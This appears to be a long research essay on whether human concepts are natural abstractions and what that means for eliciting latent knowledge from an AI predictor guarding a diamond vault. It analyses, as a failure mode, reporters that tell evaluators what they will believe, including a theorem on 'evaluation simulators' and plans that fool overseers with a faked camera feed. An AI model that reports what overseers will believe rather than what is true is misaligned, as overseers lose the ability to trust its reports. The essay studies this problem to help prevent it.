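Agreement gets weaker above the species level. The Kalam of New Guinea have a category that covers birds and bats but excludes the cassowary, a large flightless bird. In 1997 Alejandro López, Scott Atran and colleagues asked American students and Itza' Maya from Guatemala to sort the mammals of their own regions. Members of each group largely agreed with one another, and both groups' classifications resembled the scientific one and departed from it in similar ways. The Maya gave more weight to ecology, such as where an animal lives.

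These studies are among the best evidence for human-compatibility, since the groups had little contact with scientific biology and the species boundaries were there before anyone named them. However, they tested an easy case, because neighbouring bird species in any one valley rarely interbreed, which leaves clear gaps between them that often fill in when a biologist collects specimens across a continent. The scientists were also human, with the same eyes and similar habits of sorting, although DNA now provides a check that depends less on how an animal looks.

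### Colour words as compression

The visible spectrum is continuous, without gaps like those between kinds of birds, and languages divide it differently. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, while many languages use one word for both blue and green. If people took their concepts directly from physical structure, these differences would be surprising.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, found a regularity behind the variety. They used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named 330 colour chips, and added data for English. A speaker has a slightly blurry impression M of a colour and says a word W, from which a listener tries to reconstruct the colour U. A good naming system minimises

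I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

where the first term is the system's complexity in bits, the second is how much the word tells the listener about the colour, and β sets how much accuracy is worth. Three equally common words that speakers always apply consistently cost about 1.6 bits, and eleven cost about 3.5.

For each value of β, there is a best achievable score. The actual languages came within about 0.2 bits of it on average, and they generally did better than artificial versions of themselves in which researchers had shifted every boundary around the colour wheel. So people do not divide up colours arbitrarily. But the best system has few words when β is small and more when β is larger, so efficiency narrows the possibilities to a family of good systems without making any one of them the correct one.

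The structure that colour vocabularies compress also comes partly from the human eye. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured the distance between colours on a scale based on human vision, and used naming data to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. Dogs have two types of colour-sensing cell where most people have three, and many birds have four. An efficient set of colour words for a bird would therefore differ from ours, even for the same paint. "Red" is a natural summary for someone with human eyes who wants a vocabulary of roughly a certain size.

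### Do language models sort things as people do?

Language models offer another comparison, because they have no eyes and didn't evolve. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. They grouped the items by how similarly each model represents them and compared the groups with the human categories. The match was well above chance, and bigger models were not reliably better. But the models' representations poorly reflected which items people consider typical of a category, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. By the study's measure, the models also compressed more efficiently than people did. Shani and colleagues suggest that human concepts give up some compactness in return for flexibility and detail.

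Du and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the odd one out of three objects, and collected 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 everyday objects. They summarised the choices with 66 dimensions, many of which had an obvious meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a food. The dimensions resembled those that earlier researchers had found in human choices about the same objects.

Neither result provides much evidence about the physical world. The models learned from text that people wrote, so the shared-data objection from the previous section applies in its strongest form.

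Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) tried to get around this objection with made-up colour names. They gave language models a naming system with random boundaries, asked them to learn it from a few examples and extend it to other colours, and used the answers as examples for the next round. Over many rounds the systems became more efficient and more like those of real languages, as they do when people perform the same task. This suggests that the models have a bias towards efficient categories and don't only repeat familiar words. It doesn't completely answer the objection, since the models were trained on a lot of text about colour and could have drawn on it while learning the new names.

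### From lattices to harm

It is usually easy to detect a person in a room. As with a dog, almost any part of a human body is enough to identify it, and the body also warms the air, blocks light and makes noise. The uncertain cases concern whether that body counts as a person. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a girl named Jahi McMath brain-dead while a ventilator kept her heart beating. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject brain death on religious grounds. The move changed her legal status while requiring almost no change in her body, and she was legally alive there until 2018.

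"Harm" follows physical structure less closely. A surgeon and an attacker can make the same cut. To decide whether it harmed the patient, you need to know what would have happened without it, what she cares about, and perhaps whether she agreed to it. Her preferences have some physical basis in her brain, but asking her may not reveal them. Wentworth thinks people are poor judges of what they like, and doubts, for example, anyone who names kale salad as a favourite food. Nothing in the room records what would have happened without the cut, so someone has to work it out from a model and choose which alternative to compare with.

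The table runs roughly from concepts whose boundaries physical structure nearly settles to those where it settles very little.

| Concept | Where the physical evidence is | What else fixes the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond lattice | In almost any tiny piece of the stone | How many flaws and impurities to allow |
| Dog | In most cells and in the body's shape | Where to divide a continuous line of descent from wolves |
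| Person in the room | All over the body and its surroundings | Law and custom about when a person's life begins and ends |
| Jade | In any chip of either mineral | Carvers' and traders' decision to use one word for two minerals |
| Red | In any patch of the surface | Human eyes and the number of colour words in the language |
| Genuine diamond | Usually in impurities and growth patterns | A rule that origin matters, even for a perfect copy |
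| Gemstone | In facets, settings and other signs of use | Taste, fashion and the market |
| The same diamond as yesterday | In the stone's path through time | Conventions about copies, repairs and replaced parts |
| Stolen diamond | In the path, documents and people's memories | Ownership and consent |
| Harm | In injuries and in the victim's brain | The victim's interests, consent and what would have happened otherwise |

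## How far naturalness would help to elicit what a predictor knows

The diamond lattice is at the top of that table, so it is a good case for working out how much the natural abstraction hypothesis would help if it were true. Suppose that the stone is a natural summary of the vault, that the word "diamond" refers to this summary, and that every good predictor of the vault has a variable equivalent to it. The owner still has to find the variable and get an answer out of it. Wentworth regards this as one of the main uses of his theory, but he has only sketched how the search might go, because nobody can yet calculate which summaries a trained predictor uses.

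### Finding the diamond in the video

The sketch treats the predictor as a probability distribution over the frames of the video, given the system's actions:

P(X1, X2, …, Xn | actions)

This is the predictor's own distribution, so any summaries in it are ones that its forecasts implicitly rely on, even if they are wrong about the vault. The next step is to compute a summary F that is much smaller than the video and makes most frames approximately independent once you know it. In principle, you could find F by repeatedly resampling the frames and keeping the information that survives.

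F includes anything that many frames share, such as the texture of the wall, the brightness of the lamp and the look of the diamond. If one frame shows a dark speck in the stone, the predictor will predict the same speck in hundreds of others, so F includes it. A moth that crosses the picture in frames 192 and 193 gives no information about the rest of the video, so F leaves it out.

You can also cut each frame into patches. A few patches of the diamond are enough to show its position and orientation, which let you predict how its other patches look. Its positions in two successive frames predict its position in the next one. The rule for that prediction is also a summary, because you could learn it from any of the 3,598 runs of three successive frames in a minute of video at 60 frames a second. So Wentworth expects to recover the diamond's appearance, position and motion without any labelled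 scenes.

### When the later diamond is a picture

Now suppose the predictor forecasts that a thief will cover the lens halfway through the video with a screen showing a diamond. If the thief uses a stock picture, a speck on the real diamond in the first half gives no evidence about how the diamond looks in the second half. The video then contains two separate abstractions that look alike, and each is consistent only with itself.

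Suppose the predictor gives a one-in-ten chance that a stone has a visible speck in a certain spot. The first half of the video provides about 0.47 bits of information about whether the second half shows the speck if the stone stays in view throughout, but none if a stock picture replaces the stone.

This comparison has to cover all the openings to which the predictor assigns some probability. Within a single known opening, the speck is either definitely present or definitely absent, so its presence can't carry information about anything else. In practice, one could edit a speck into the opening frames, run the predictor again and check whether the speck appears in its forecast.

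A perfect display defeats the test, and even an ordinary thief could make one by recording the camera's feed for a minute and playing it back on the screen. The recording contains every speck the camera can resolve, so a speck edited into the opening frames also appears in the forecast. Dimming the lamp or turning the pedestal would expose the recording, because it can't show changes that happen after it was made. But a live computer rendering that follows the lamp and the pedestal would pass even this check, and a system that searches huge numbers of plans for one that passes might well find it.

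The test can also give false alarms. For example, if a jeweller polishes the speck away, the correlation disappears even though the diamond is still there. But few people compare specks between frames, so the test could catch some fakes that a human viewer would miss.

### What a lazy predictor never works out

The theft happens behind the screen. From then on the stone has no effect on the picture, so a predictor that only has to forecast the picture gains nothing by tracking the stone. An efficient predictor might stop tracking it, much as a video game doesn't draw rooms the player can't see. Wentworth calls this the fundamental barrier to answering questions about off-screen events. An example may be the video model that lost track of a rolling ball about a quarter of a second after a mask covered it.

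He proposes to fill in the hidden part using the predictor's summaries, which include rules for how things move. One could start from the last visible state of the room and apply those rules, even though the predictor never does so itself.

The rules for the diamond alone would wrongly predict that it stays where it is, because they leave out the thief who picks it up. The calculation has to include the thief's hands and what he is likely to do with them, which the predictor could have learned only from thieves on camera. Mistakes also accumulate, since no later frame corrects them. If each hidden second brings a 1% chance of a mistake that matters, the chance of avoiding one is 55% over a minute and 0.2% over ten minutes.

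The result probably doesn't count as something the predictor knew. By the informal criteria in the original vault report, some feature of the model's computation has to track the diamond and help the model predict well. A lazy predictor has no such feature once the screen is up. Similarly, someone who has learned long multiplication doesn't yet know what 4,817 × 263 is. The owner may care only whether the answer is right, but there is less reason to trust it, because training repeatedly checked the predictor's forecasts of the picture and never checked a forecast of the hidden room.

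A predictor that models only what it needs to predict the video must still model any tampering with the camera, because the tampering affects the picture. Christiano and colleagues point out that the owner doesn't need to know where the diamond is. The owner need only ask whether the video shows what is actually happening in the room and reject every plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the tampering works.

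This seems to be the best reply to the problem of laziness, but it doesn't cover every theft. If a thief swaps the stone for a good fake during a power cut, the camera shows exactly what is in the room afterwards, but a lazy predictor may never have computed whether that is the real stone or the fake.

Unlike a lazy predictor, a full microphysical simulation computes the atoms in the thief's pocket as precisely as those in the camera, so it leaves no gaps to fill in. But it has no convenient variable for the diamond, whereas a lazy predictor may have one, even if it stops updating that variable.

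The essay *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* imagines a room with a person and a computer that predicts what a camera will see by simulating molecules. The person fully understands that you want to know what is actually going on, but still has to work it out from the molecules. The neighbour test makes that quick for a diamond, but nobody has written such a test for most other questions.

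### Dividing the summary into things

Even if the owner managed to compute F, it would mix everything together in a single bundle, like the natural latent between the two halves of the room. Apart from the computation F requires, Wentworth knew of no bigger obstacle to using it than this mixing.

A crude check would be to count the possible values of F. When the diamond on the screen is separate from the real one, the two can differ, so F has more possible values than it would with a single diamond. But adding a chair to the room would also raise the count, so a higher count alone wouldn't show that the diamonds are separate.

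Wentworth's better idea is to redraw some variables more often than others. Resampling slowly loses even widely shared information, and the more often you redraw the pixels that carry it, the faster it fades. If you redraw the diamond's pixels ten times as often, information about the diamond should fade about ten times sooner, while information about the wall's texture should last as long as before. If you redraw every odd-numbered pixel more often, everything fades faster together, because odd-numbered pixels show a bit of everything. You might be able to sort F into separate things by trying many groups of pixels and seeing which pieces of information fade together.

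It would be difficult because the diamond's pixels also carry information about the lamp, so the lamp's brightness would fade a little faster along with the diamond. Also, when the diamond moves, different pixels show it in each frame. Wentworth called this an "obvious" next step, but he hadn't yet done the mathematics. He hoped to finish it within a few months, but how to represent the summaries was still an open problem in 2025.

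### Matching a variable to a word

If the division works, the owner gets a list of variables without names. *ELK Thought Dump* treats semantics, or how things get their meaning, as the core of the whole problem. It compares beliefs to a map, which has a scale and a key that relate it to the land. A list of natural summaries has no such key, so even if the summaries are accurate, the owner can't tell from the list what they refer to.

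Naturalness makes the key much easier to reconstruct. Suppose the list has 1,000 yes-or-no variables, and one of them records whether the stone is on its pedestal. The owner labels 20 scenes. If the other 999 variables are unrelated to the stone, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels, so the chance that any of them does is about one in a thousand.

If "diamond" doesn't have to correspond to a natural variable and can be the exclusive-or of any set of the 1,000, there are 2^1000 possible combinations, and 20 labels will typically leave about 2^980 of them. Nearly all of those are useless for labelling the next scene.

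This worry has a more general version in logic. The reporter is like a dictionary that assigns a part of the predictor's state to each human word, and training is like a search for a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true. For a large predictor and a modest number of answers, many dictionaries will do this, including ones that translate "diamond" as the predictor's variable for eggs. More labels and a penalty on complexity will eliminate most of them.

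A more troublesome kind of reporter would still be possible. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that any consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have recipes for constructing one. A reporter could learn a similar recipe. It would predict what the teacher would say about a scene, then construct a dictionary under which the predictor's state makes that true. Each answer would be a correct translation according to some dictionary, but the reporter would be no more useful than a human simulator. The argument idealises neural networks heavily, and nobody has shown that training produces reporters like this. Even so, requiring a reporter to translate the predictor's state truthfully is too weak unless something determines which dictionary is intended.

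Philosophers have had a similar argument about ordinary language. Around 1980, Putnam used results from logic to argue that our use of words doesn't determine a single interpretation, since many interpretations make everything we say true. David Lewis replied in 1984 that some properties are more natural than others, and that an interpretation is better if it assigns natural properties to our words. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions could turn Lewis's reply into a test. The dictionary would be allowed to translate "diamond" only as a variable that passes the test, and an improvised mixture of unrelated parts usually won't.

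Some interpretations of a model would still be equally natural. In classical physics, the equations for a planet circling a star have the same form as those for a charge circling an opposite charge, so researchers may not be able to tell from a model's structure alone which of the two it describes. A few labelled cases would settle the question. A variable's history might also help. "Neptune" refers to the planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and others learned the name from them. Similarly, if researchers see a variable first form while the predictor is training on clips of diamonds, they have some evidence about what it stands for.

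The predictor's natural variables can also make finer distinctions than the owner's words. Someone in 1763 might keep a jadeite cup in a vault, a century before Damour distinguished jadeite from nephrite. If a thief replaced it with a nephrite cup that looked the same, the correct answer to "Is there still a jade cup in the vault?" would be yes, but the owner would probably want to know about the swap. A good reporter would say that the answer leaves out a distinction the owner has no word for.

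### What people will believe about the diamond

The 20 labels ruled out variables unrelated to the diamond, but they can't rule out the human simulator's variable, which is whether people will believe the diamond is there.

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that this rival is the more useful of the two variables, at least to a model that predicts people. To predict what someone will say and do when deciding whether things are trees, a model needs the procedure that person really uses, including how a good fake fools it. Whether the thing is actually a tree matters much less. The essay also doubts that "actually a tree" is well defined. The phrase might mean whatever the person would conclude after unlimited study of biology, but that study might never reach an answer, or might reach a wrong one.

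The doubt about definition is weak for diamonds, since chemists worked out long ago what a diamond is, but the point about usefulness is stronger. After a well-hidden theft, the guards stay at their posts, the insurer's records still list the stone and the owner still boasts about it. The belief that the diamond is in the vault leaves traces all over the city, while its absence affects only one room. If redundancy is the mark of a natural abstraction, that belief is at least as natural an abstraction as the diamond's actual location.

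A predictor that forecasts only the vault's camera needs a variable for whether the picture shows a diamond, though it may not need to model anyone's beliefs. That variable usually matches what a viewer would believe, and the frames of the video carry more redundant information about it than about the real diamond.

The truth is more useful to a predictor that has more to forecast. If the story continues until the thief sells the stone to a buyer who tests it with a heat probe, the forecast depends on what the stone is made of. In the essay's similar optimistic case, "actually a tree" may be useful to the model, or easy to compute from what it already represents, because some abstractions are more universal than others. A good part of the author's remaining optimism rests on this possibility, although the author also expects a model's concepts to drift further from human ones as it surpasses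 people.

The essay also reports Collin Burns's argument that very little information should be enough to pick out the truth. Correct answers to questions that nobody can answer yet would distinguish a reporter that tells the truth from one that says what people think, and a few might be enough. One such question is whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. If naturalness has reduced the owner's candidates to the fact and the belief, a single reliable answer about a scene where they differ would identify the fact.

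That answer is difficult to get. A short specification can also require an enormous amount of computation, as the essay notes, so the truthful reporter might still be a large, complicated network that training is unlikely to find.

A commenter asked whether the ordinary, foolable concept could be good enough for a system that isn't optimising very hard. The author thought this plausible but was more concerned with far more capable systems. The vault is a bad place to rely on that concept, because a search for plans whose videos look good tends to select plans that fool people.

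### A theorem about feedback on answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about human simulators into a theorem. They describe the world with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are an agent's decisions, and one is the score that the agent is trained to raise. In their main example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and people ask it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers don't observe it, so the score can depend only on what an evaluator believes.

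In their terms, an answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own model. Suppose a football referee always follows a linesman, and knows that the linesman is right 99% of the time. The referee is honest on every call but truthful on only 99% of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to settle the question. So an evaluator who always knew the truth could reward honesty by rewarding correct answers.

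Real evaluators make mistakes, some of which are *learnable*, meaning the agent can predict them from what it observes. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that gets the best possible score is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator will believe. For example, if people reliably mistake cubic zirconia for diamond, the answer "diamond" scores best for a cubic zirconia stone. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

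The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator is right in every training scene but would be wrong in some other kind of scene. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. In training, the same answers are best for both. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator therefore does as well in training as any agent can, and a training method that does not favour some of these equally good agents over others may produce it. If the thief's screen fooled the evaluator, this agent would report that the diamond is safe.

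The theorem concludes that training *may* go wrong, but gives no probability that it will. Friedl and colleagues call a training method *indifferent* between two agents if, for all its developers know, it could produce either one. Assuming indifference already assumes much of the conclusion. A method might in fact favour honest agents, and the theorem would show only that its developers can't be certain of this. It therefore makes the earlier argument by Christiano and colleagues more precise, but gives no reason to think the danger is more likely.

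The theorem also assumes that the agent and the real environment have the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside. In effect, they assume most of what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Even when "diamond" is a variable in the agent's model and the owner's word refers to it, an honest answer is not guaranteed. They also ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model. Naturalness would therefore make their definition of honesty easier to apply, but it wouldn't by itself give the agent a reason to be honest.

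### Feedback that depends on the inside

In the theorem's formal setting, an agent is only a rule for choosing a policy in given circumstances, so two networks that always behave alike count as the same agent. But researchers can examine a real reporter's internal workings and change the state of its predictor.

Suppose researchers have found one variable in the predictor for the diamond and another for what the feed shows. They change the diamond's variable, hold the feed's fixed and ask whether the diamond is there. A direct translator changes its answer and a human simulator doesn't, although the two agreed on every labelled scene. If training rewards that change, it favours the direct translator, and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they mention feedback from interpretability methods, which try to work out what happens inside a network,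 as a direction for future work.

Naturalness would be most useful here, because it indicates what kind of variable to look for. Researchers still have to distinguish the diamond from the picture of it before they can change one without the other. This is fairly easy in a particle simulation with readable coordinates. They can delete the diamond's atoms while the screen covers the lens, and they know the right label for the scene because they made it. In a trained network, they would be relying on the division and matching that nobody yet knows how to do.

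Another possibility is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts, by asking it what chosen parts of the predictor represent and comparing its answers with theirs. Its answers would then have to depend on the predictor's structure. But the experts would be evaluators too, and if they predictably misread certain parts, the best-scoring reporter would reproduce their mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish forecasts in which the diamond remains in the vault from those in which it only appears to. As in the center's glider example, the method looks for the reason behind a correlation in the model's output. In ordinary scenes, frame after frame shows a diamond because light from the same stone keeps reaching the lens. If this reason doesn't explain the diamond in a new forecast, the owner can reject the plan. The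 method doesn't require matching a variable to the word "diamond", and even a lazy predictor has to represent where the picture comes from.

A sceptic can object that this comes close to defining the problem away. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual reason still explains the picture, but if the usual reason still applies, it is hard to say in what sense the predictor knows. This matters for the swap during the power cut. A predictor that never distinguished the two stones would have the usual explanation for the picture of the fake. The method would then approve the plan, and the owner would lose the diamond without the predictor ever knowing it was gone.

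## What follows if human concepts are not natural

So far the owner has had the advantage that "diamond" refers to something a good predictor would probably represent anyway. Other words may lack this advantage for several reasons. People's interests, rather than anything in the room, may decide where a word applies. The predictor may forecast events from large-scale patterns that nobody has noticed. Or it may have no parts that anyone would call concepts.

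### Boundaries that depend on what people want

Suppose the owner asks whether a break-in harmed the guard. The predictor may track every bruise and still have no variable whose value changes at the point where people would say harm begins. Someone would then have to specify that boundary for the reporter. We can estimate how much information this could take with a simple count.

If the predictor describes each incident with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the guard bled or had agreed to the risk, there are 2^20 possible combinations, or about a million. If the concept's boundary is arbitrary, each combination needs its own label, because the labels for all the others don't determine it. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so the reporter needs about a million bits. Each extra feature doubles that number, so 30 features would require about a billion. By contrast, specifying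 which of 1,000 natural variables a word refers to takes only about 10 bits.

| What the reporter has to learn | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 natural variables a word refers to | 10 |
| A rule that combines three of those variables, with one numerical threshold | About 40 |
| A boundary that is arbitrary in 1% of a million cases | 10,000 |
| A boundary that is arbitrary in all million cases | 1,000,000 |

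The jewellers' "genuine diamond" belongs in the second row. Its three variables are the lattice, the number of facets and the stone's origin. Specifying each variable takes 10 bits, and picking a minimum of 17 facets from 128 possible values takes 7 more. So a convention with no physical basis can still take little information to learn if people state it in terms of natural variables.

Nobody has managed to state "harm" that way. But the concept can't be completely arbitrary, because people apply the word to new cases without consulting a list. Their brains contain some procedure for this, and a model of that procedure would let a reporter apply any human concept. So the length of this model, J, is roughly the most bits any human concept needs.

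The human simulator consists mostly of this model of a person, which has length J. A truthful reporter for "harm" would also need the model, plus code of length D that turns the predictor's variables into an account of what really happened. The truthful reporter's total length is J + D, while the human simulator's is J plus the small amount of code needed to pass on a video that the predictor already produces. A penalty on length therefore favours the human simulator, even if the predictor is small. The diamond lattice avoids this problem because the neighbour test needs no model of a person.

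More labels wouldn't fix this. People can label only the incidents they understand, and if the concept's boundary is arbitrary, those labels carry no information about incidents that only a sophisticated plan would cause. The reporter must rely on some regularity to extend the labels to those incidents, and for an unnatural concept the obvious one is how people judge.

### Patterns that people have no words for

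A predictor might also work at a higher level than human concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, without referring to what any individual person believes or wants. Insurers already do something similar on a small scale when they forecast how many jewellers will report thefts next year without modelling individual thieves.

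The predictor's variables may track perfectly natural patterns that people have missed. In that case, abstractability holds, and different AI systems may even converge on the same patterns, but the owner's question is more detailed than the predictor's variables. If she asks whether the guard took a bribe, the predictor may only have a variable for something like the general state of the security trade, which implies a certain rate of bribery.

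Christiano and colleagues point out that one can translate such principles into predictions about individuals, and that the AI should be good at predicting what individuals say. They worry that training would then find the human simulator instead of the real translation. In some cases there may be nothing to translate, because the predictor never computed whether a particular guard took a bribe.

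I don't think this failure matters much for the diamond. A predictor of the vault's video has to get the stone's position right in every frame, which it can't do from statistics about the jewellery trade. The failure matters more for questions about institutions and long-term plans, where a forecast can be accurate overall without predicting any of the details people ask about.

### Models without recognisable parts

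Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, which are hard to describe almost by definition. They suggest a few forms these mismatches might take. A model's rules about how to think might be hard to separate from its beliefs about the world. The model might also represent a familiar structure in two ways at once, or reason directly from a mass of correlations that captures important regularities but has no hierarchy of parts and wholes.

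A reporter can sometimes recover a human concept that a predictor represents only through many correlations. Suppose a predictor has no variable for the diamond, but has 400 independent cues, such as scuffs on the carpet and a draught from the door, each of which correctly indicates whether the stone is there 55% of the time. A majority vote of the cues is right about 98% of the time. A reporter that adds them up has in effect found the missing variable, and a linear probe could do the same. Recovery is harder when the meaning of each cue depends on many others, so that a scuff is evidence of theft in one scene and evidence against it in another. In that case no short rule extracts the information, although the predictor still contains it.

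Christiano and colleagues thought it more useful to look at existing systems than to tell abstract stories. In 2021 they wrote that large language models contained some computations they could recognise and many they couldn't. The models might mostly use human concepts, which researchers only had to find. But some of their thinking might be alien, with no short explanation, and become harder to understand as the models surpassed people. It would then be increasingly unclear whether a model's words explained its own beliefs or predicted what a human would say. Christiano and colleagues found both possibilities plausible and thought nobody knew enough to be confident.

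This kind of mismatch also undermines the usual way of checking an interpretation. Christiano and colleagues note that if identifying "diamond" in the predictor takes more information than describing the predictor, a reporter can easily create the structure researchers are looking for itself. A long enough formula can extract nearly any pattern from nearly any set of numbers, so finding the pattern provides little information about the predictor.

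### When the best model has no diamond in it

People could try to avoid the mismatch by adopting the AI's model of the world as their own. Christiano and colleagues consider a speculative method for this called *imitative generalization*. A program searches through changes to the human's network of variables, and a second model predicts what forecasts a person would make after accepting each one. The program keeps the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. Someone with the improved network then operates the vault and labels the scenes.

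Ideally, the search would add something useful, such as a better account of transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the network that predicts best may contain none of the familiar variables. People could then use it to forecast the video, but wouldn't know how to label any of its variables except the video itself. The search might also keep a variable called "diamond" but change what it stands for, which is at least as bad, and worse if nobody notices.

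Scientists have dropped variables before. Eighteenth-century chemists explained the burning of charcoal and other fuels by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and modern chemistry has no quantity that corresponds to it. But the word "charcoal" survived that change, and later the arrival of atoms and quantum mechanics. This is decent evidence that words for ordinary objects are robust, though only for people, who can't compute with 10^22 atoms and need some kind of shortcut. A predictor with far more computing power might not need the same shortcut.

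Wentworth and Lorell's theorem limits what a good model of the room can discard, so dropping a variable doesn't necessarily delete its information. But the owner loses the label on that information and has to find the information again.

### Recognising the room in the code

Christiano and colleagues address this case with a thought experiment in which aliens give us the code of our simulated universe. It suggests that checking a correspondence may be far easier than discovering the model it applies to.

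A correct correspondence might "click into place" because a wrong one could fit only by luck. Suppose a proposed dictionary between code and everyday life takes 1,000 bits to write and reproduces a million independent yes-or-no facts. There are at most 2^1000 dictionaries of that length. If a wrong one gets each fact right half the time, the chance that any wrong one fits all the facts is about 1 in 2^999,000.

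Decipherments work in a similar way. Michael Ventris proposed in 1952 that the ancient script Linear B recorded an early form of Greek. The archaeologist Carl Blegen then tried Ventris's sound values on a tablet that Ventris hadn't seen, and the signs he read as "tripod" stood beside drawings of three-legged cauldrons. Few scholars doubted the decipherment for long after that.

The argument depends on the dictionary being short. A million-bit dictionary could store the million facts it was meant to fit, so its fit would prove nothing. People could recognise the entry for a natural concept when they found it, because it would be short, but the entry for an unnatural concept might be so long that a good fit would be no evidence that it was right.

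Even a short dictionary can describe people's beliefs instead of the room, since the two agree on every fact that people are sure of.

Christiano and colleagues suggest telling a direct translator from a human simulator by examining *why* a reporter's answers fit what people expect. People expect that a diamond in the room at 7:10 will probably still be there at 7:11. A direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor has some internal structure that makes diamonds stay put, whereas a human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for stories that people would find consistent.

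Christiano and colleagues proposed treating "this reporter matches up the two models correctly" as a hypothesis. Researchers would compare the probability of finding a particular explanation, or "reason", for the fit if the hypothesis were true with the probability of finding it for a random reporter. If the ratio outweighs the initial improbability of a correct match, they should accept the reporter. Once they notice that a human simulator searches for consistent stories, its consistency no longer counts as evidence of a correct match. Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about this approach, but they admitted that it was vague and that they couldn't say exactly what a "reason" is.

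### Yudkowsky and Wentworth

According to Wentworth, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known doubter of the hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looks for the smallest difference in belief that would explain their disagreement about AI. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects natural abstraction and expects AI systems to use concepts alien to humans, at least where it matters. He quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use".

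If human concepts were not natural, Wentworth would find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit in the AI system. The system couldn't robustly follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words meant, and interpretability would offer only weak correlations that failed in new situations. More realistically, he thinks, the translation would fit but be long, so people would need great precision to instil it. He gives Yudkowsky's side of this disagreement a probability of about 10–20%.

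A reader objected that a powerful AI system would surely understand human concepts, since it would have to talk to people and could pass their exams. Wentworth, arguing for a view he doesn't hold, replied by describing a system that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains people, but it doesn't use their concepts to think. To hold a conversation, it simulates what would happen after each sound its speaker could make, then emits the sound that achieves its goal. To pass an exam, it predicts which answers the grader will mark as correct.

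That is a human simulator, and Wentworth reached it without mentioning a reporter or any flaw in the labels. Another commenter explained why good exam results wouldn't be reassuring. While a person is there to approve or reject the system's actions, the system only has to predict a real physical event. When nobody is there, "what the person would approve of" has to refer to something inside the system's model. A quantity that matched the person's reactions during training could then differ completely from how the person would react.

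Yudkowsky's comment on the post is milder than the view Wentworth attributes to him. He expects some overlap with human concepts in the purely predictive parts of an AI's model of nature, and writes that "it wouldn't surprise me to find distinct thoughts in there about electrons". He expects less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and much less for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. In his example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no notion of "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

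He also thinks that more of the disagreement is about whether present training methods can reliably aim an AI at any goal its builders choose, even if the goal has a compact translation. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect they can either.

A year and a half later, in another reply under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth discussed the example of "easy to understand". He thinks it obvious that an AI wouldn't use this concept internally as people do. But he suggests, without being confident, that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. If so, the AI would have the concept but use it for a different purpose.

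Having the concept might be enough for a reporter, since the owner only wants an answer and doesn't care how else the predictor uses the variable. But the variable would be part of the predictor's model of people. To answer whether a hidden event harmed the guard, the reporter would have to apply people's standards to what really happened, and it would be easier to apply them to what people will see. Wentworth's reply therefore makes the standards available without making the truthful reporter's task any easier than the human simulator's.

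One commenter who rejects the hypothesis still expects powerful AI systems to understand people very well. On this view, predictions made with human concepts have a certain amount of error, and a system must use different concepts to reduce it much further. The system can still understand people by modelling their flawed picture of the world, much as a historian can explain a medieval doctor's reasoning without believing in the four humours. The position is coherent, but it needs a reason why better predictions require replacing the old concepts. Quantum chemistry, for example, predicts the behaviour of diamond far better than a jeweller can while still describing the same lattice.

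The two men may not disagree about diamonds. A commenter who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute remembered Yudkowsky as the more optimistic of the two of them about ontology identification, because the idea of carbon atoms in diamond is stable. The commenter didn't know whether Yudkowsky still thought so. If he does, a question about the guard's welfare would test their disagreement better than the vault does.

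### What the owner could do instead

The owner could avoid unnatural words and ask only about their natural components. Instead of asking whether the break-in harmed the guard, she would ask whether he is breathing, whether any bones are broken and whether anyone gave him a drug. She would then judge for herself whether he was harmed, so she wouldn't have to specify the unnatural part of the concept. But she has to think of the right components in advance, and the system searches for plans whose answers she will like. If one plan in 10,000 passes all her questions and still does something terrible that she didn't ask about, a search through a million plans will find about a hundred such plans.

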